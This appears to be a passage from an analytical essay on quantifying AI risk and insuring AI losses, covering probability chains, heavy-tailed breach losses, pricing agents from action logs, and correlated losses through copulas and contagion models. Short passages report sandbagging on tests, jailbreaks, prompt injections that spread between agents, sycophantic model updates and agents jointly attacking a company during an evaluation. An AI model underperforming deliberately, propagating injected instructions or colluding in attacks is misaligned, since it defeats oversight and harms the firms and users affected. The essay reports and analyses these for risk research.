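That is more than six times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the AI is strong. Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

The analyst can get the right answer by multiplying if the probability for each step assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the earlier steps. An attacker who has succeeded at the first step probably has the strong system, so the chance of succeeding at the second is higher than 30%.

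| Step | Chance considered on its own | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 48% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 50% |
| All five | 0.24% | 1.6% |

SaferAI's researchers deal with much of this problem by asking experts to assume that the previous step succeeded and to give separate estimates for each level of AI ability. But experts still have to make the adjustment in the right-hand column in their heads, and someone who thinks about each step in isolation will write 30% every time.

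The method doesn't account for dependence between the four main factors. For example, if attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them. Suppose there is an equal chance of ten groups with a 5% success rate or 30 groups with a 15% rate. Multiplying the average number of groups (20) by the average success rate (10%) gives two successes per round of attempts, but the true average is 2.5. SaferAI could model such links, but experts would have to estimate how strong they are, and *Quantitative AI risk assessment* leaves open whether poor estimates would be better than none. Dependence between victims is a separate problem that matters more to insurers.

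### Do long chains make disasters look too unlikely?

Critics of this kind of calculation often worry that any event will look improbable if it is divided into enough steps. An expert who is nearly sure of a step may write 95% out of caution when 99% would be right. This hardly matters for one step, but repeated over ten steps it lowers the overall probability from about 90% to about 60%.

In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, but Trump won. As in the table above, a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strength that makes the later ones easier.

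Experts can also count the same obstacle twice. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the previous ones succeeded, so the whole attack has a 22% chance. If an expert instead gives the chance of completing each step and all those before it, the answers are 60%, 36% and 22%. Multiplying these gives under 5%.

A chain also describes only one route to the disaster. If ten independent routes each have a 0.24% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 2.4%, and an analyst who models only one will miss nine-tenths of the risk. An analyst can also overestimate the risk by listing ten far-fetched routes and assigning 1% to each, which gives a total of nearly 10%. Splitting an event up therefore tends to lower the estimate when all the pieces must happen (an AND gate) and raise it when any one is enough (an OR gate).

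A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that SaferAI should ask cybersecurity experts directly how much annual damage they expect. An expert answering that question can allow for things the model leaves out, such as companies spending more on defence when losses grow, governments stepping in, or criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts answering a broad one may each imagine a different scenario. It cited three studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question up gave better estimates, but granted that the findings might not apply to AI.

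SaferAI also argued that the steps show where people disagree. If two experts put the annual harm at $50 million and $5 billion, nobody learns much from the numbers. But if they agree about everything except how many new criminals AI will attract, they know what to investigate. The commenter objected that experts may agree on every narrow question and still reject the total, because they don't believe in the model that connects them. Their agreement on the steps would then hide the main uncertainty. SaferAI said it would like to ask for both the steps and the total, and use each to check the other, but hasn't had the time or money.

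Comparing an expert's overall estimate with the product of the probabilities they give for each step seems the right test. If the overall estimate is ten times the product, the expert must have made a mistake or know of something the model omits, and either would be worth finding out.

### Allowing for a flawed calculation

A calculation that gives a very small probability may itself contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg work out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which takes the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its main example. The probability of a disaster is

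P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a mistake.

| Calculated risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall risk, if a wrong model means 1 in 1,000 |
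|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 101 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 in a million |

The last row shows that reducing the calculated risk a thousandfold barely changes the overall risk. The effort would be better spent checking the model. For ordinary probabilities, the correction hardly matters. If the calculated risk is 10% and the risk given a wrong model is 30%, a 1% chance that the model is wrong raises the total only to 10.2%.

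The other two numbers are hard to choose. Analysts can estimate how often models are wrong from the record of similar ones, but they have to guess the risk if a model is wrong, because that is a situation they haven't understood. Using the formula at least stops them from treating that risk as zero.

According to Murray and colleagues, US aviation regulators require that failures preventing a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a developer argued that its AI system met a comparable standard, but the risk would be one in 1,000 if that argument were flawed. The developer could support its claim only if the chance of a flaw were below one in a million, and no argument about current AI systems deserves that much confidence.

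Bayesian networks can use a "leak" term, a standard way to account for causes that nobody has modelled. If the modelled routes give 0.24% and the analyst allows 0.5% for unmodelled causes, the total is about 0.74%. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, so its estimates cover only the routes in the model.

The estimates for every scenario start from test scores, so they could all be wrong at once if those scores are too low. Scores may be too low because the testers didn't bring out the AI system's full ability, or because the system deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor if analysts added it to the network.

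### From biology tests to the risk of an epidemic

AI companies also test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results have to be converted into risk in the same way. Murray and colleagues describe work by the researcher Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical finding, for example that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

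The increase in risk implied by such a finding depends heavily on the starting point. If the risk is proportional to the number of people with the skill, raising the share from 5% to 15% triples it, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth. The analyst also has to know how much of the total risk comes from lone amateurs. If they account for a fifth of it, tripling the risk from them increases the total by 40%.

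The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, rather than calculating it from the steps of a scenario. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

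An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The experts considered several abilities together, so the increase can't be attributed to the virology test alone. They may also have reasoned that a world with such AI would differ in other dangerous ways, so AI helping terrorists may not account for all of the increase.

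Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk without AI can plausibly be. If an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets one epidemic from an attack every two years without AI, the analyst has made a mistake. Estimates of most AI risks can't be checked this way.

### Gaps in AI risk modelling

Jackson and colleagues organised a workshop with 22 experts to work out what the field still lacks. Their list of open questions covers how to structure the models, how much of the risk they include, how to combine evidence, how to test and update the results, and who should be responsible for them. SaferAI's work shows why most of these questions are hard to answer.

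The researchers chose only nine of 560 scenarios, so the results can't be added up to a total for cybercrime. They chose these nine partly because similar attacks had happened before, and none involves an entirely new kind of attack, such as one by an AI agent acting alone. Murray and colleagues think the method could extend to humans losing control of AI, but SaferAI said in the forum discussion that it is taking a more qualitative approach to that risk. The method therefore gives no probability for the death of a tenth of humanity.

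Each factor depends on a single benchmark, although an attacker would need several abilities and no single benchmark measures them all. If each factor depended on two benchmarks, experts would have to make an estimate for every pair of scores. With five levels on each benchmark, they would need 25 estimates per factor instead of five.

Testing the results is harder still. Human and simulated experts can agree and both be wrong. SaferAI hopes to predict the results of experiments in which people attempt attacks with and without AI. One of its models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attempts will rise by enough that security companies should notice. But AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to show that AI caused the rise.

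The inputs also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues used one survey in which the average ransom payment halved in a year, from $2 million to $1 million. Someone needs to keep the models current, but nobody has that job yet. Developers following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must model risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

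## Loss models built on data breaches

SaferAI relied on experts for many of its numbers because there are few records of harm from AI. Researchers have a much longer record of data breaches, in which an organisation loses control of personal information such as card numbers or medical files. They fit a statistical model to past breaches and use it to simulate future ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same basic formula, which comes from insurance, to AI catastrophes.

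### Simulating a year of losses

The model treats both the number of losses and the size of each one as random. If N losses happen in a year, with sizes X₁, X₂ and so on, the total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

A computer draws the number of losses in a year from one distribution and the size of each loss from another, then adds up the sizes. Suppose an insurer's clients together average ten losses above $1 million a year. In one simulated year, the computer might draw eight losses, of $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2.1 million, $2.7 million, $4.5 million, $10 million, $27 million and $150 million. The total is $199 million, and three-quarters of it comes from a single loss. After simulating ten thousand years, the analyst ranks the totals to get an exceedance curve, as modellers do for hurricanes.

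The simplest distribution for N, the number of losses in a year, is the Poisson, which assumes that losses happen independently and at a constant rate. If the average is ten a year, 20 or more losses happen in about one year in 290. The negative binomial distribution lets the rate vary, which makes bad years more common. With the same average but three times the variance, 20 or more losses happen in about one year in 17.

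Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found that the daily number of reported US breaches fits a negative binomial distribution well and a Poisson very badly. They suggest this could be because different groups attack different organisations at different rates, or because firms announce breaches on Fridays or before holidays to limit publicity.

Gomes (2026) describes the usual distributions for loss sizes in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, which applies the model to the cost of software subscriptions. The gamma makes the arithmetic easy, the lognormal suits strongly skewed costs, and the generalised Pareto suits catastrophes.

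### Fitting the tail

An insurer needs probabilities for losses larger than any on record. Extreme value theory offers a way to get them. The analyst chooses a threshold u, discards every loss below it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it:

P(loss exceeds u + x, given that it exceeds u) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and its tail index α is 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. A theorem justifies using this one family of curves for a wide range of risks, provided the threshold is high enough. The analyst then extends the curve beyond the data.

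A low threshold includes ordinary losses that may follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves too few losses to fit. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, had to choose a threshold when they used the logarithms of breach sizes to test for a largest possible breach. A threshold of about 1.8 million records left 102 breaches, and one of about 20 million left only 20. Their estimate of ξ was −0.36 at the lowest threshold but fell below −1 at thresholds above about 9 million. They chose 5.4 million, which left 50 breaches, because the estimated maximum was roughly stable at that threshold and above.

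Even with the right threshold, a small sample leaves the tail index uncertain. For a simple Pareto tail, the standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses. With fifty losses and an estimated index of 1, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.3.

### What a small change in the tail index does

Suppose again that an insurer's clients have ten losses above $1 million a year, and that the sizes follow a simple Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (u/x)^α. The number of losses above $1 billion to expect each year is

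10 × (1 million ÷ 1 billion)^α = 10 × 0.001^α

| Tail index | Losses above $1 billion per year | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0003 | 3,200 years |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 13 years |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 6 years |

A loss distribution with a tail index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. With an index of 0.7, losses ten times larger are only five times rarer, so losses between $10 million and $100 million cost twice as much in total as those between $1 million and $10 million. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion cost twice as much again, and the expected loss grows without limit as larger losses are included. With an index of 1.5, losses ten times larger are 32 times rarer, so each tenfold range adds less than a third as much as the one before, and the mean is finite.

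No real loss is infinite, but the premium then depends on the largest possible loss. The next table gives the insurer's expected annual cost if its contracts cap the payment for each loss.

| Most the insurer pays per loss | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $29 million | $241 million |
| $10 billion | $30 million | $505 million |
| $100 billion | $30 million | $1.03 billion |

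An actuary hardly needs to know the largest possible loss under the lighter tail, but under the heavier one, raising the limit tenfold doubles the fair premium. The insurer may never have seen a loss near that limit, and its average past claim won't help much, because that average will usually be too low until an enormous claim arrives.

Pooling also stops working if the tail index α is below 1 and nothing limits the losses, because a typical year's total then grows in proportion to the number of losses raised to the power 1/α. For an index of 0.7, an insurer with a hundred times as many clients has a typical total about 720 times as large, so its typical cost per client is about seven times as high. If each loss is capped, pooling works again once the insurer has enough clients, but it needs many more than it would with a lighter tail. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021)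 observes that earlier research gave cyber insurers no proven rule for deciding when a set of heavy-tailed risks is suitable for pooling.

### What the breach studies found

In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, an early estimate of the tail, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that a Pareto distribution adequately fit breaches of more than about 70,000 records but not smaller ones, probably because the database lacked many small thefts. Later studies with more data reached different conclusions.

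| Study | Data | Fitted sizes | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 events, mainly in the US, 2000–2008 | Pareto, tail index 0.7 ± 0.1 | Frequency rose until July 2006, then levelled off; sizes stable |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2,253 US breaches, 2005–2015 | Lognormal | None in size or frequency |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 619 breaches above 50,000 records, worldwide, 2007–2015 | Pareto with a maximum, tail index falling from 0.57 to 0.37 | Frequency nearly stable; tail growing heavier |

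Researchers disagree about the tail partly because they fitted different sets of breaches. Edwards and colleagues used breaches of every size, tried more than 20 distributions and rejected all but the lognormal, though their largest breaches deviate from it. They note that the tail of their lognormal is indistinguishable from the Pareto tail that Maillart and Sornette found. But a lognormal always has a finite mean, and the two curves diverge beyond the range of the data.

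In a hypothetical lognormal distribution, the median loss is $200,000 and the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 3. Between $10 million and $100 million, its tail falls as fast as that of a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.7. An analyst with data only in that range could fit either curve, but the two diverge at larger losses.

| Loss exceeds | Lognormal | Pareto fitted between $10 million and $100 million |
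|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 52 | 1 in 52 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 440 | 1 in 260 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 1,300 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 6,600 |

The curves differ by less than a factor of two at $1 billion but by a factor of about 25 at $100 billion. An insurer selling $10 million policies can ignore the choice of curve, but for someone estimating the chance of a societal-scale loss, that choice could matter more than anything else in the model.

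The studies also tested for different trends. Edwards and colleagues asked whether breaches in general were getting larger, while Wheatley and colleagues asked whether the tail was getting heavier, which can happen while the typical breach stays the same size. This difference doesn't fully explain their conflicting results, because Edwards and colleagues also found no increase in malicious breaches above 500,000 records. Geography may explain some of the remaining conflict, since in the worldwide data the frequency of large breaches was stable in the US and grew elsewhere.

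Heavy tails make trends hard to see. One industry report of the time implied that the number of stolen records had risen by 282% in a year. Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend and got an increase that large in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. Total losses can also seem to accelerate even when the underlying risk is constant. Maillart and Sornette calculate that, with a tail index of 0.7, the running total grows roughly as time to the power 1.4, because a longer period is more likely to include an extremely large breach.

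Wheatley and colleagues estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, and they expected this maximum to grow by half within five years. Seventeen months after their data ended, Yahoo disclosed that attackers may have taken the login details of some 500 million customers, as eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* mentions. The estimated maximum had closely followed the largest breaches known at the time, and this larger breach showed that it was too low.

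*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that reported events in an industry database became substantially more frequent between 2008 and 2016. The database also covers extortion, phishing and other fraud, some of which grew quickly, so the result is compatible with a stable rate of data breaches. Better reporting could also have contributed to the increase.

### From records to dollars

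All three breach studies measure size in records, but insurers pay dollars. Edwards and colleagues compared two ways of converting one to the other. The first is a flat $201 per record, which makes a breach of 80 million records cost $16 billion. The second, based on private data, makes the cost grow more slowly than the number of records:

cost ≈ $2,165 × records^0.7584

This puts the same breach at about $2.1 billion. For all US breaches over three years, the flat rate gave a total of $9 billion to $179 billion, and the second formula gave $4 billion to $20 billion.

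Converting records to dollars also makes the tail thinner. If cost grows as records to the power 0.76, a tail index of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.92 for dollars. With ten losses above $1 million a year, the average wait for a billion-dollar loss is 13 years at an index of 0.7 and about 59 years at 0.92. Applying the records index directly to dollar losses could therefore overstate the risk several times over.

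Direct cost data show that the typical incident is a poor guide to the worst. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that its researcher Sasha Romanosky found a typical cost of about $200,000. His study covered more than 12,000 incidents from 2005 to 2015, according to Anderson's *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) gives the same typical loss for ten years of public incidents and reports that the losses fit a lognormal distribution.

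Romanosky argued in an interview with NetDiligence that the median loss is more useful than the mean for understanding what most firms face. He is right, but an insurer has to pay the total of all losses, which depends on the mean. In the invented lognormal example above, the median loss is $200,000 and the mean is $18 million.

Cybersecurity Dive reports a median loss of $47 million for a set of "extreme" incidents. Of these, 28% cost more than $100 million, and about 5% of the firms, including Facebook, Merck and FedEx, lost more than $1 billion. A fall from 28% to 5% over a tenfold increase in loss size corresponds to a tail index of about 0.75, which would make the mean dollar loss infinite. This estimate is rough because it relies on only about five losses above $1 billion. If there had been three, the index would have been about 0.97.

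### What changes when AI causes the loss

Carpenter and colleagues point out that an analyst has to know something about what could go wrong before drawing the size of an AI loss. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one event. If a faulty update to an AI model costs 1,000 firms $1 million each, the analyst can record this as one loss of $1 billion or as 1,000 losses of $1 million. The annual total is the same, but the first choice produces a heavy tail and the second produces a year with an extraordinary number of small losses. Insurers have to make the same decision when they write contracts, and Trout and colleagues suggest that new AI policies specify what links several claims into one loss.

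Breaches are naturally measured in records, and their heavy tail has a plausible explanation. The largest breach at an organisation tends to grow with the organisation's size, and a few organisations are enormous. Maillart and Sornette also infer that once attackers are inside, taking many records is hardly more difficult than taking a few. An AI agent that leaks customer files could produce a similar tail. If an agent sends payments to the wrong accounts, the loss depends on its permissions and on how soon someone notices, so there is little reason to expect the same tail index.

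Many losses don't involve stolen records or even an intruder. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 public losses from cyberattacks, software failures and AI errors. The largest is the 2024 attack on the payment company Change Healthcare, which was projected to cost $2.3 billion, much of it from disruption. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 2012 when its own automated trading went wrong. Among the smallest losses, Air Canada had to pay a customer $812 in compensation after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares.

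Edwards and colleagues suggest that breaches may have stayed stable because attackers and defenders improved at about the same pace. When an AI agent deletes a database by mistake, there is no attacker, so there is less reason to expect losses from such errors to be stable. How often an agent makes them depends on how reliable it is and how much work people give it, both of which are changing quickly.

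Breach data are already incomplete. Almost 40% of the events in Wheatley and colleagues' data had no recorded size, and informal surveys cited by Edwards and colleagues suggest that firms fail to report 60% to 89% of security incidents. AI losses are also hard to attribute. Trout and colleagues explain that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in existing cyber, professional and general liability policies, which don't mention AI. An insurer can pay a claim under one of these policies without ever recording that an AI system caused the loss. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database that combines public reports with insurers' private data.

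Claims data also understate the largest losses. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer records both a $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss as $10 million. Suppose losses above $1 million have a true index of 0.7. About a fifth of the claims will reach the limit, and an analyst who treats those payments as the full losses will estimate an index of about 0.87. The average wait for a billion-dollar loss would then appear to be 42 years instead of 13. Gomes explains that actuaries can correct for this by recording such a loss as "at least $10 million". They still have to assume that the pattern of losses below the limit continues above it.

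### Pricing AI agents from records of their actions

Because insurers have almost no claims for losses caused by AI agents, Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task from a log of what the agent did. They supplement the log with information about the customer, because a command that is harmless on a test database can cause severe damage on a live one. They use fixed rules to score every action, mainly by how hard it would be to undo, and combine the scores into a number between 0 and 1 for the whole task. They then use a formula to convert this number into a probability of failure, and multiply that probability by the likely damage, adjusted for the terms of the policy.

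In one of their examples, an agent repairs some code and then changes a customer's live database without a trial run. Reading files gets a score of zero, the database change gets 0.62, and the task as a whole gets 0.29. The probability of failure is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.29)) ≈ 22%

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, which includes an extra charge for bad outcomes. Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task, especially when the researchers estimate that a human review for this kind of customer costs about $80. In this example, the score is more useful as a signal to stop the agent before it touches the database.

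In the main result, from 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every customer the same price gave an average error of $17,700, and pricing from the logs reduced it to $569. But the simulator chose a true probability of failure for each task, then used it both to generate the agent's action scores, with some noise, and to calculate the "correct" price. The logs therefore already contained most of the information needed to set that price, and the small error shows only that the method can recover that information.

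On records of 5,000 real coding tasks, the score did much worse. When a failed task was paired with a successful one, the failed task got the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model trained on the sequence of actions reached 68%. These tests also measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether it caused a loss that an insurer would pay for.

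Xu and colleagues also applied their method to 1,000 real coding records and found that intervening before risky actions reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The researchers' rules assigned a dollar value to each record, so neither the losses nor the savings were real. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review doesn't validate the size of the losses, and they present their results as a comparison of policies rather than final insurance rates.

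Accurate prices for individual tasks didn't make the simulated insurer safe either. With a moderate extra charge for tail risk, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 24% of simulated periods. A much larger charge raised this to 80% but drove customers away. The simulated insurer had no capital or reinsurance, so these figures aren't comparable with the 99.5% in the EU capital rule, but they show how much it would depend on both. The method also excludes agents with open-ended goals, because their tasks are too varied to compare with past ones.

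Trout and colleagues recommend a related approach, in which insurers use an agent's scores on performance tests as a substitute for claims data. Test scores and action logs accumulate much faster than claims, and they could help an insurer see which clients' agents make the most mistakes. However, these data are far less informative about severity. An insurer that observed a million uneventful tasks could conclude that failures are rare, but could not tell whether the tail index of losses was 1.5 or 0.7.

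## Why AI losses can strike many firms at once

An insurer can fail if a thousand moderate losses occur in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because its AI system fails. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 3.

Now suppose 0.2 percentage points of each firm's risk come from a shared failure, such as a faulty update to an AI model that all of them use. The insurer still expects ten claims a year, so the break-even premium stays at $10,000 per firm. But the standard deviation of the number of claims rises to about 44, and in one year out of 500, on average, all 1,000 firms claim and the insurer owes $1 billion.

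The insurer would probably not notice the difference from its own records. In the other 499 years it gets about eight claims a year instead of ten, so its results look slightly better than those of an insurer without the shared risk. There is a 96% chance that the shared failure will not happen in the insurer's first 20 years.

### Common shocks

The example is a simple common-shock model. The analyst lists the events that could hit many clients, estimates each event's probability and the share of clients it would hit, then adds the independent losses. The results depend heavily on how the shared risk is arranged. In every row of the table, each firm has a 1% chance of a claim, and in all but the first row, 0.2 percentage points of that risk are shared. The last column gives the loss that the insurer must be able to absorb under the EU's one-in-200-year rule.

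| Shared risk | Claims when it strikes | How often | Standard deviation | One-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3 | $19 million |
| One failure hits every firm | 1,000 | 1 year in 500 | 44 | $17 million |
| Three providers with a third of the firms each | about 340 | 1 year in 167 | 26 | about $340 million |
| One failure hits a random quarter of firms | about 260 | 1 year in 125 | 22 | about $250 million |

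The most dangerous arrangement has the lowest capital requirement because a once-in-500-years failure is too rare to count under a one-in-200-year rule, and the rest of the portfolio is a little safer than in the first row. Spreading the firms across three providers cuts the worst likely loss by two-thirds but raises the requirement twentyfold, because a failure at one of the three is common enough to count. An insurer that looked only at the capital requirement would have a reason to concentrate its clients on a single provider.

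To use a common-shock model, an insurer needs to know which clients depend on which provider, how often providers fail, and how many dependent clients would lose money from a failure. Insurers mostly lack even the first piece of information. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same models, clouds or data sources.

### Copulas

When analysts know that firms' losses tend to rise together but can't list the causes, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that links the firms' separate loss distributions into one joint distribution. This lets them model the size of each firm's losses separately from how strongly those losses move together.

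In the Gaussian copula, each firm gets a hidden score from a normal distribution, and any two firms' scores have a correlation of ρ. A firm with a 1% chance of a claim has one when its score is among the highest 1% of possible values. The Student t copula also divides all the scores in a given year by the same random number. When that number is close to zero, every score moves far from the average at once. This happens more often when a second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, is lower.

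To compare the two, analysts use the coefficient of tail dependence. For firms A and B it is

λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(A's loss is above its u-quantile, given that B's loss is above its own)

At u = 0.99, this is the chance that A has a one-in-100-year loss in a year when B has one. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the limit for both copulas.

 For the Gaussian copula it is zero, and for the t copula it is

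λ = 2 × T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)])

where T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29, T is 0.127, and λ is about 0.25. The table gives the chance that A has a loss as rare as B's, for the same correlation.

| Rarity of B's loss | Gaussian copula | t copula (ν = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 20 | 24% | 34% |
| 1 year in 100 | 13% | 29% |
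| 1 year in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the link between the firms fades as losses get rarer. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) notes that this happens for any correlation below 1, so two variables can be strongly correlated and still be nearly independent in the extremes. Under the t copula, the link persists even when the correlation is zero, where λ is about 0.08 for ν = 4. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes that there is no general relation between ordinary correlation and dependence in the extremes.

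Tail dependence is also separate from the heavy tails of single losses. According to *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, it depends only on the copula, not on the distribution of each variable. Even a perfect estimate of the tail index of individual AI losses therefore gives no information about whether those losses will occur together.

For the 1,000 firms, the choice of model matters enormously.

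| Model | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 900 claims in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | practically zero |
| Gaussian copula (ρ = 0.63) | 44 | 1 in 23,000 |
| t copula (ρ = 0.63, ν = 4) | 60 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Common shock | 44 | 1 in 500 |

I chose the correlation so that the Gaussian copula has the same average and standard deviation as the common shock.

The two models give the same results for every pair of firms, but a near-total loss is about 46 times more likely under the common-shock model. The t copula comes closer to the common-shock result, but it too spreads the dependence over many moderately bad years instead of concentrating it in one disaster.

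An analyst can estimate ρ from data on enough ordinary years. Estimating ν requires data from years in which several firms had extreme losses together, and there are hardly any of these for AI. The choice between the copulas therefore depends mostly on the analyst's judgement about whether a hidden common cause exists.

### Contagion

Some losses cause others. A compromised AI agent may send malicious instructions to agents at other firms, and those agents may then do the same. In a contagion model, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The usual contagion model for claims over time is the Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for aftershocks.

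The most important number is m, the average number of further claims that each claim directly triggers. If μ claims a year start from outside causes, the expected total is μ/(1 − m) and the variance is μ/(1 − m)³, as long as every chain of claims ends within the year and most firms are still unaffected. Each row below averages ten claims a year.

| m | Claims from outside causes | Standard deviation | Years without any claim |
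|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 32 | 37% |

If outside causes start an average of one claim a year and m is 0.9, more than a third of years have no claims and a few have very many. When m is close to 1, small errors in estimating it matter a lot. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total from 10 claims a year to 20. If m is 1 or above, an outbreak can keep growing until no vulnerable firms are left or someone stops it.

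To estimate m, an analyst needs the date of each incident and some evidence of which incidents led to others. Ten claims in the same week could mean that an attack spread from firm to firm, or that one faulty update reached all ten. The two causes call for different prevention, because isolating infected firms stops an attack from spreading but doesn't fix a faulty update.

### What firms that use AI have in common

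Most obviously, many firms depend on the same few companies for their models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market, citing a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They also describe the 80% as a share of deployments, which may not be the same as market share. Neither measures how much firms would lose if a model failed, which is what an insurer needs to know. A firm may spend a lot on a model that helps draft emails and lose little if it fails, while another may spend very little on a model that approves refunds and lose much more.

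A provider can cause problems without an outage. In 2025, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because it sometimes reinforced users' delusions. A provider may also retire a model that many firms rely on, which changes all their risks at once. Trout and colleagues add that a new model can raise everyone's risk even if it has no flaws, by giving agents new abilities. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities.

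AI models run on cloud services, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use. Firms also share applications and tools. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed customer data.

Attackers can reuse a successful method against many targets. Some "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, work on models from several companies. Researchers have also built prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) that make the agent pass them on to other agents. A contagion model suits these cases. So far they have been demonstrations. Trout and colleagues also point out that developers rebuild much of their software every few months, so old weaknesses have less time to accumulate.

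Agents can also fail together in ways that none would alone. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as an "evil" character and posted the results online. Bing then found the posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the research organisation METR. Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time, and consider it too early to estimate their frequency or cost.

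Even without a technical failure, an appeals court can raise the risk for every firm with a chatbot on the same day by ruling that firms are liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Suppose a ruling doubles each of the 1,000 firms' chance of a claim to 2%. The claims are still independent, but the insurer now expects 20 a year, more than the 19 it planned for in its worst year in 200. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

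### Different models, similar mistakes

Trout and colleagues see two protections against a failure at one provider. Providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. A backup helps if the main model goes offline, but if the main model gives a wrong answer, the backup helps only when it gets the same case right.

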